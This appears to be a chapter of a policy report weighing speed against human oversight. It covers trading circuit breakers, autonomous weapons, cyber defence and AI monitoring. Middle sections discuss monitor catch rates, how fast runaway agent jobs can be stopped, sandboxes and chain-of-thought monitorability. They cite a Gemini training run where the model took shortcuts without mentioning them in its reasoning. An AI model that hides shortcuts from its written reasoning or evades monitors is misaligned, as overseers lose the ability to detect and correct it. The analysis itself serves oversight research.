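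In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that regulators often place people "sloppily" in automated systems. The usual mistake is to assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A person may be better than the machine at handling unusual cases but lack the time, information or authority to handle them, and the combination can have faults that neither had alone. They want regulators to set rules for the whole system, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors.

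They also point out that people are in the loop for different reasons, such as correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, being accountable for the outcome, or providing *friction*, which means slowing decisions down on purpose. Friction always conflicts with speed because its purpose is delay. Correcting errors conflicts with speed only if nothing faster than a person can find them.

Human review hardly slows a system when reviewers approve actions without really checking them. One reviewer could approve all 3,000 of the earlier fleet's hourly actions by spending 1.2 seconds on each. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. A developer that claims to combine speed with human review should therefore have to show how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

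People oversee AI systems better when they don't have to keep pace with them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which staff study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. A bank could use systemic oversight to find out whether its lending system treats some groups unfairly, without slowing the system down. But, like sampling, it is a poor safeguard against mistakes that do serious harm the first time they happen.

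### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) revealed that a false report had sent American forces after a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells the story in detail. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data on the ship's cargo. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings, and sent them up the chain of command in a report that looked like any other.

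Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely, according to CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

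CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the remark about war is one person's opinion. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but says it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error.

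The episode is evidence both for and against human review. The analyst and the commanders missed the mistake, but the officials who looked again caught it, because they had time and questioned the report instead of acting on it. Suppose three people in a chain would each catch half of such errors. One error in eight gets through if each person checks the evidence independently, but half get through if the second and third trust the first person's report. If a system had turned the chatbot's answer directly into an order, nobody would have had a chance to review it.

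Faster targeting leaves less time to recheck targets. Keating describes reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of Palantir's AI command system, Maven. Officers may have studied many of the targets long before, so the figure doesn't measure how carefully they reviewed each one. But one strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because the system held outdated data. Palantir has since responded partly with an automatic check, in which Maven reviews its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

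### Automatic stops in financial markets

Traders have long used programs that act faster than anyone can follow, so their markets have had time to develop safeguards. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. At one point the price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

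Then an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in five seconds. The pause worked because the exchange had decided beforehand what sort of fall should trigger it, and because buyers had a moment to return.

The pause also put little burden on traders. It lasted five seconds, about 0.02 per cent of a stock exchange's day. Because everyone had to stop at once, no firm lost its place to a faster rival, as a firm that stopped alone might well have. But the rule covered only the futures. Some individual shares went on to trade at a cent and others at $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The following month, regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares too.

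On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no effective way to stop its trading software when it malfunctioned. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old function Knight had stopped using years before. This function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades, built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and lost over $460 million.

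Human attention was little help. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but staff didn't treat such messages as alerts. Once the unwanted trading began, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

A simple automatic limit would have worked much better. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading. Positions were growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. It would hardly have slowed Knight's normal trading, so the firm didn't have to choose between speed and safety.

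The exchange's rule and the limit Knight needed both depend on a number a computer can measure instantly, and neither requires anyone to judge whether a particular trade is wise. Both are also suitable only where stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe in trading, but a missile-defence system that stops may let a missile through.

### Why a computer can check a proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and one person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct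 the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Each step of such a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel tests whether it does. This check requires no understanding of prime numbers, just as somebody can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, but this is a far smaller job than reading 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version, which one person could read in about five weeks, appeared within days. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed it.

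Speed and safeguards don't conflict in the search for proofs. Checking a proof doesn't slow down the search, and mathematicians have much more use for a proof they can trust. A proof has no effect until somebody relies on it, so the check can take as long as necessary. An agent's command to delete a file, by contrast, takes effect immediately unless something blocks or delays it.

Computer checking works in mathematics because mathematicians can define a correct proof completely. An incomplete definition can mislead people. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a program puts any list of names into alphabetical order, but forgets to require that it keep all the names. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is in order.

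If the conditions for a correct sort are incomplete, somebody soon notices and adds the missing one. But nobody could write down every condition of a fair hiring decision, or of a sound judgement about a ship's cargo. A computer could have confirmed that each statement in the analyst's report cited a real document, but it could not have proved that the documents justified the conclusion, which was where the report went wrong.

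### Monitors that make judgements

When nobody can specify correctness completely, a developer can have a second AI model judge what the first one does. Such a monitor makes mistakes, as people do, but it can work at the agent's speed. In the fleet that performs 3,000 actions an hour, three are seriously harmful. If a monitor held back 90 per cent of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would send about 33 actions an hour to a person. At two minutes each, they would take about 65 minutes to review, so the company would need slightly more than one reviewer instead of 100. Nearly 99 per cent of actions would go ahead without waiting for a person.

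The monitor would still let through about 12 harmful actions in a forty-hour week. At the earlier figure of $10,000 each, they would do $120,000 of damage, as much as the fleet earns that week. If the monitor caught 99 per cent of harmful actions, the damage would fall to $12,000, and the fleet would be well worth running even if its owner paid for all the damage. A capability can therefore look safeguard-incompatible when people do all the reviewing, but not once a good enough monitor is available.

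A developer can estimate how good its monitor is by planting faults and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 299 of 299 planted faults, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults like those, though real faults may differ. In the example, 11 out of every 12 actions that reach the reviewer would be false alarms, which could make the reviewer less attentive.

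OpenAI uses automated monitors in its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes programs that watch a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If computing power is the limit, the 20 per cent overhead mentioned earlier would cut monitored models' output by about 17 per cent, whereas full review by one person cut the example fleet's output by 99 per cent.

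### The oversight gap in AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and it is hard to specify in advance what good research looks like. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The paper distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its *capacity*, which is the oversight its staff, expertise and tools would allow. A company may use less than its full capacity to save time or money.

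Suppose a laboratory's AI produces 100 results a week that need careful review. The staff could review 60 but review only 40, leaving a gap of 60 unreviewed results. The laboratory could close 20 of that gap with its existing capacity, but to close the other 40 it would have to add capacity or produce less. Now suppose output doubles, and better tools double both the laboratory's capacity and the number of results it reviews. It still reviews 40 per cent, but the gap has grown to 120. If each unreviewed result is as risky as before, the total risk has doubled.

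Chan and colleagues give reasons to think automation could narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Automation could also give researchers more time for review, although they might use it to speed up development instead. More capable systems may also make fewer errors.

They also give reasons it could widen. AI research may produce results that people struggle to understand, and companies may employ fewer researchers to examine them. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Faster progress would also make each decision to train the next model more consequential, because it could lead to a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

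The paper proposes ways to find out which effects are stronger. For example, companies could record how often they rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and study past work to see which errors their reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues expect the studies of past work to take the most effort. They are probably worth it, because the time staff spend reviewing is a poor measure of what they catch.

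### What a fast system does in 35 seconds

After somebody finds a problem, the AI system has to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. While Control Room is down, the software refuses all requests.

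How much can happen in 35 seconds depends on the system. The table assumes that agents work at the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, and that Knight traded at a steady rate:

| System | What it does in 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| One coding agent | One or two tool calls |
| The fleet of about twenty agents | 29 tool calls |
| 10,000 agents, as in OpenAI's work on fluid flow | About 15,000 tool calls |
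| Knight Capital's trading system in 2012 | About 52,000 trades, losing $6 million |

Stopping within 35 seconds is fast enough for most purposes with one coding agent, but whether it is fast enough with 10,000 depends on what they can access. If 0.8 per cent of their actions were irreversible, the rate among Anthropic's customers, they would take about 120 irreversible actions before they stopped.

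The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to intervene. Control Room is much faster than the process in the OpenAI incident described earlier, when stopping the run took two and a half hours. But in that incident 18 minutes passed before a person began to look, and in that time 10,000 agents would make about 465,000 tool calls. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, staff pause flagged activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitors can pause a job without waiting for a person if the risk is serious enough.

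Developers can also limit the harm that agents could do in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, among the company's protections during research. If a sandbox holds, agents can work at full speed inside it, and even thousands of mistaken tool calls do no damage outside. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so developers need good evidence that a sandbox will hold before they rely on it.

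### Readable reasoning

A monitor can step in earlier if it can read what a model intends to do. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that a model working on a hard problem often has to use this text as working memory, so the text can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out. They also say that the record is imperfect and that developers could lose it by changing how they build and train their models.

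Korbak and his co-authors ask developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and weigh them in decisions about design, training and release. If further training made a model's reasoning less readable, for instance, its developer might choose to keep an earlier version. They want developers to treat a loss of readability as a drawback, though not always a decisive one. A company that compared only the performance of two designs would overlook it.

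Developers have to decide early whether a model's reasoning will be readable. A customer can turn approval requests back on by changing a setting, but if a model was built to reason in an unreadable form, its developer would have to retrain it or build a different one. Readability is therefore a good candidate for a duty that applies before a model is built, because a rule that covered only use would come too late.

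Google found that training can damage this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had made the written reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. Aviation regulators in the United States shield pilots from some penalties when they report their own mistakes for a similar reason, since punishing every report would reduce reporting without making flying safer.

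Overseeing models in this way is getting harder as they improve, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Keeping models readable will put a developer at a disadvantage to the extent that less readable designs turn out to perform better. A developer can forgo a small improvement without losing much ground, but if the improvement is large, a company that keeps its models readable will fall behind unless its rivals have to do the same.

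### Where the conflict is real

| Relation between speed and safeguards | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Computer-checked proofs; a trading firm's position limit | The check is precise and costs little or no speed |
| Better design removes the conflict | Trading pauses for a whole market; office agents whose riskiest actions wait for review; research agents in a reliable sandbox | Most of the work can continue at full speed, or every rival has to stop at once |
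| Real conflict | Agents that attack other people's networks; weapons that choose targets faster than anyone can assess them; a large advantage that depends on unreadable reasoning | The actions do irreversible harm too quickly, or nobody can tell in time whether they are right |

The duty not to build matters most in the last row. An automatic check can't replace human judgement there unless somebody can describe the harmful actions well enough for a machine to recognise them, and a late correction doesn't help if nobody can undo the damage.

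Developers have a financial interest in believing that better design will remove the conflict, since they could then build the system. That belief is reasonable when a check has already passed realistic tests at the planned system's speed and scale. Knight's $2 million limit had no effect when the losses began because the firm had never connected it to the trading system.

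## Does unsupervised speed make defenders safer?

The argument from defensive necessity puts speed ahead of safeguards when the two conflict. That makes sense only if an unsupervised defence protects people better than a supervised one. Armed forces have had weapons that can fire by themselves for more than forty years, so there is a record to check.

### Five seconds before impact

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships around 1980, is a last defence against missiles. It can hit them from about 1.5 kilometres away, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. Nobody could judge several missiles one by one in that time, so sailors can set the gun to find, track and shoot at them by itself. Defense One (2015) reported that the need for speed had led at least 30 countries to deploy defences with a similar mode, including the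 US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot.

Speed decides the outcome against such missiles, because a gun that waited for approval would often fire too late. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue for a ban on autonomous weapons but treat these older defences as a separate class. The defences are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, shoot at objects instead of people, and repeat preset actions in fairly predictable surroundings. An operator can also switch them off.

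These limits reduce the harm from mistakes but do not prevent them. In 1991 a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri and did little damage.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares weapons that home in on enemy radars to explain why containment matters. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a flying bomb, can circle for over two and a half hours looking for one. A drone with several missiles could hunt radars all day without human approval. The same fault in their targeting software would do the least damage in the HARM and the most in the drone, which could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

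Phalanx's record may also be a poor guide to newer systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why one fired. Nobody can reliably predict what a machine-learning system will do in conditions unlike its training data.

Humans can sometimes approve each use of a weapon even when warning times are very short. A land-based version of Phalanx called C-RAM protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. As Scharre describes it, the computer aims the gun and marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person then confirms that the target really is a rocket or shell and that the airspace is clear. The person can keep up because they only have to check those two things.

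### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles over much longer distances. They did their main job well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. The crews had to act quickly because the missiles were in flight for only three to seven minutes, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

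But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the first case, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly failed, as it often had in exercises. The Patriot still needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. Scharre cites an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

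The second accident happened despite a new safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders had put launchers on standby after the first, so that somebody would have to take a second look before they fired. The software stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track of an incoming missile, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at any threat on the system. The interceptor found no missile and probably homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18.

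Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been in Safeguard's way, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated a high risk of error. The Army used much the same logic in Patriot, which works in crowded lower airspace. In 1992 Hawley warned about relying on the automatic mode, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

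In 2003 friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriots engaged. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, an error rate of one in 20,500 flights, but those two made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. When real targets are so much rarer than friendly flights, a large share of even a very accurate system's engagements will be mistakes.

A crew might still be right to fire on weak evidence. The MIT slides suggest that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a lost aircraft ten, a crew that wants only to minimise deaths should fire at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a missile. A toll of 1,000 assumes something like a chemical warhead. With 28 deaths from a missile and two from a lost aircraft, the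 threshold is about 7 per cent. These figures support firing when in doubt, but they don't justify skipping a check that takes only a few seconds.

Supervision failed in both accidents, so they don't show that a person in the loop would have prevented them. But people did stop the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft, since the faults behind the first accident were likely to recur. The day after that accident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his plane.

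The Army also lost much of its defence because of the accidents. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even to protect themselves. Hawley says there is often too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected. A defence can't protect anyone if its own side is afraid to switch it on, so anyone who wants a fast defence also has a practical reason to want good safeguards.

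An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating Patriots manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, though it accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees about heavy attacks, which could overwhelm people approving each shot.

A defence can fail for reasons other than slowness. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, recalls that in 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A software timing error that grew the longer the battery ran had made the system search the wrong part of the sky, so removing the operator would have made no difference.

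### When both sides are fast

Speed is more dangerous when each side's machines react to the other's than when the attacker is a missile, which can't be provoked. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each has a split second to respond to signs of attack, because the side that waits may lose its drones. A sudden turn, or a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could make one swarm fire and the other fire back before anyone has decided to start a war.

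Two programs can each do what their owners asked and still go wrong together. In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the second kept its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by roughly a quarter, until the book was listed at $23.7 million. The booksellers could have found the problem by testing the programs together, but enemies can't run such a test because they won't share their software.

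A bookseller eventually noticed the problem and stepped in, and stock exchanges can pause trading for everyone. In war, nobody has the authority to make all sides pause. Scharre (Foreign Policy, 2018) calls the possible result a "flash war".

He also points out that copies of the same software fail together. Suppose each of 60 operators has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an unusual signal. If they judge independently, even five errors are extremely unlikely. If 60 batteries run identical software with the same 1 per cent chance, the average number of errors is unchanged, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 60 fire at once.

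Altmann and Sauer add that cheap, expendable swarms would be hard to defend against, so each side would be tempted to attack first. They accept that runaway escalation is mainly a risk when both sides have such weapons. A country whose enemy lacked them might gain speed with little risk of runaway escalation, at least until the enemy acquired them too.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the same problem in a 2019 article. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk summary, he focused on the possibility that autonomous weapons will act faster and leave people with less control. *Risky Business*, from the nuclear-risk group NTI, says he warned that a country able to win faster can also lose faster. Leaders who fear a sudden defeat may then set their nuclear weapons to launch automatically before they can lose them.

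Horowitz has since also set out the opposing case, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear war, so both have good reasons to be cautious. He expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries that doubt this, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate.

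He also notes that faster detection can give people more time to think. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and analysts need eight to confirm the launch, leaders have 12 minutes to decide what to do. Software that confirmed it in one minute would give them 19. Because the software speeds up only the warning, leaders gain this time without giving up control of the response.

Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. The argument that interacting machines are dangerous is plausible, but no two armies have yet fought with forces that respond to each other without any human involvement.

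### A wargame and a false alarm

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), in which people played out a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players could change how much autonomy their systems had, and they did so partly to show resolve. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The study also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising attempts to de-escalate.

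The most worrying result is that the players used autonomy as a signal. Like Schelling's buyer with his bet, a player who hands control to a machine makes a threat more believable by giving up the freedom to back down. If both sides do this, a false alarm can start a fight that neither can stop.

This is weak evidence about how often that would happen. RAND calls the work exploratory. One escalation in one game could occur at almost any underlying rate, and any wargame's result depends on its designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave. A better test would have similar teams play the same crisis with fast and slow systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from 2023 that come closer to this design, in which experienced national security professionals were randomly assigned to different conditions. But the conditions differed in how much the players knew about a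 rival's AI, not in how fast their own systems acted.

The most famous evidence for keeping a person involved is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

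The case shows that a person can sometimes use knowledge that nobody has programmed into a machine. Petrov could do this because the missiles, if real, would have taken time to arrive. If a computer had been set to retaliate at once, his doubts would have been useless.

But Petrov's decision doesn't prove that human review generally makes people safer. Scharre points out that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might have doubted it too. Another officer might have followed the rules, and an engineer who had thought of it could have programmed a computer to distrust an attack by five missiles. Altmann and Sauer strengthen the case for human review by mentioning other false alarms that people caught, including one caused by a training tape. Even so, the record is bound to look favourable, because if someone had acted on a false alarm and started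 a nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it.

### The case for speed in cyber defence

The best current argument for removing human review concerns computer networks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of one minute by 2028.

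Attackers can increasingly use AI to find a flaw, write an attack and carry it out with little human help. A defender's AI can also find the flaw and write a repair, but somebody must then approve it. According to the article, waiting for that approval can now make the defender lose. And if the reviewers can't properly assess the repair, the delay doesn't make the defence safer.

The article doesn't recommend removing human oversight everywhere. It distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones, and repairing an isolated system from choosing whom to kill. This limit is sensible, because a computer cut off from a network by mistake can usually go back online within minutes, although an error at a hospital could still hurt people.

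The argument is strongest once attackers are inside. Suppose software needs one minute to detect an intruder, a person needs 20 minutes to decide what to do, and disconnecting the affected computer takes five seconds. Letting the software disconnect the computer automatically would cut the response time by 95 per cent. The grid operator in the earlier example needed this kind of speed.

Repairing a flaw is different, because human review may be only a small part of the total time. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in one hour and writes a repair in two. A person then spends four hours reviewing the repair, engineers test it for two days, and customers take another 20 days to install it. Skipping the review would save four hours out of 535, or less than 1 per cent. If attacks begin within a day, customers are exposed with or without the review.

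### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which experts had missed for decades. But finding a flaw protects nobody until maintainers fix it and users install the fix.

Installing the fix can be the slowest step in repairing a security flaw. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, mostly because their owners hadn't installed the fix. Reviewing the fix faster would hardly have helped them, since it was already available.

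Automatic installation would have protected many of WannaCry's victims. Someone who favours unsupervised defence would therefore be partly right to reply that the maintainers and the hospitals' technicians are the human reviewers, and that AI could make and install repairs without them. But somebody still has to test that a fix works with everything that depends on the software, such as a hospital's scanners.

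Attackers also use only a small share of discovered flaws. The tracker's alarming averages cover only this small group, since a flaw that nobody attacks has no time to first attack. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by working out which repairs are urgent instead of rushing all of them.

Defenders can also take a vulnerable service offline, or limit who can reach it, until engineers have tested the repair. This inconveniences users, but it doesn't require letting AI change the software without review.

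Hurried repairs can also do damage. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes outages in mid-November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to work on fixing flaws that AI had found. No evidence connected the outages, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its own, so this is one confirmed example rather than a trend.

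Whether to skip review depends on how the harm from attacks compares with the harm from faulty repairs. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws to fix and attackers will exploit 14 of them, seven during the day that review would take. If each attack costs $1 million, skipping review saves $7 million. If it also lets through 20 faulty repairs that a reviewer would have caught, the company comes out ahead only if those repairs cost less than $350,000 each on average. Most companies would do better to skip or shorten review for the few flaws that attackers are already using and keep it for the rest.

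### Where speed protects

Replacing human judgement is probably hardest in ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a mistake he made in 2009. Information from his snipers, his machine-gunners and intercepted radio messages all seemed to point to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but shouldn't have made the decision. In his view, autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or orderly airspace, but not in a street where a crouching child could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

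His story is as much a warning about human judgement as about machines. It does support his distinction between places, though, and the rest of the evidence fits it fairly well:

| Task | Effect of acting without supervision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles close to a ship | Protects | There are only seconds to act, and the targets are easy to define |
| Air defence among friendly aircraft | Protects in a heavy missile attack, otherwise adds danger | Friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles |
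| Ground combat | Adds danger | Telling fighters from civilians depends on context |
| Facing another automated force | Probably adds danger | Neither side can test how the two will interact |
| Disconnecting one's own computers during an attack | Protects if people can quickly undo it | Human decisions take up most of the response time |
| Repairing software flaws | Makes little difference in most cases | Testing and installation take longer than approval |

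The tasks in which unsupervised speed clearly protects people also leave room for real safeguards. Phalanx fires without approval for each shot, but it keeps its short range, its narrow set of targets and its off switch. Another example is a program that can only disconnect its owner's computers, and whose actions the owner can reverse. These limits make neither system much less valuable, so neither is a safeguard-incompatible capability. Both are good reasons to build fast defences with strict limits, but the case for a defence that works only without such limits needs different evidence, and so far there is very little of it.

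## Does one developer's refusal change what gets built?

A developer may conclude that a capability isn't needed for defence and still see no point in refusing to build it. According to the replaceability objection, if a rival will build the same thing a few months later, refusal seems to prevent nothing, and the careful developer loses its income and its say in how people use the system.

People who think developers should refuse reply that refusal may delay the capability, that it may change what rivals do, and that a developer may have a duty not to take part even if refusing wouldn't change the outcome.

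### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of replaceability in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, another man will take the job and pursue the research with more zeal. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility people have for their own acts.

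Ordinary moral judgments are often consistent with Williams's view. Someone who buys stolen jewellery can't excuse himself by saying that the dealer across the street would have bought it. But a duty not to take part has limits. In Williams's companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will release nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot.

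Suppose a rival's version of an AI system would do 100 units of harm and a careful developer's version would do 95. If the careful developer refuses and the rival builds the system instead, outsiders suffer 5 more units of harm. The developer might still refuse, because otherwise it would do 95 units of harm itself. If its own version would do only 20, refusing would look self-indulgent. Williams was writing about personal integrity, so his argument fits an engineer deciding where to work better than it fits a company.

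### What a delay is worth

Suppose that nobody can yet run a capability safely, that engineers will have an adequate safeguard in 24 months, and that the capability would do 100 units of net harm spread evenly over those months. The nearest rival is three months behind. If the rival is certain to build it, refusal prevents three months of harm, or 12.5 units. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival never builds it, refusal prevents an expected 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 12.5, or about 21 units. If the rival is certain to build it and is only two weeks behind, refusal prevents about 2 units.

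Delaying a capability helps only if the check is still finished on its original schedule. If engineers can't start work on the check until they have the capability to test it on, a three-month delay to the capability also delays the check by three months, and the same harm happens later.

It is also easy to overestimate the chance that a rival will build the capability if one developer refuses. The rival may be much less likely to build it then than if the developer had released a successful product, because that product would show that the capability works and that customers will pay for it.

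Persuading rivals to stop could prevent much more harm, but it is harder. Suppose four companies sell the capability, and the customers of any company that withdraws move to the others. The harm then ends only if all four withdraw. If one withdraws and each of the other three has an independent 50 per cent chance of following, the chance that all three follow is one in eight. At 90 per cent each, it is 73 per cent. The last company left would also have every customer, so it would have the most to gain by staying.

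### Influence from inside the race

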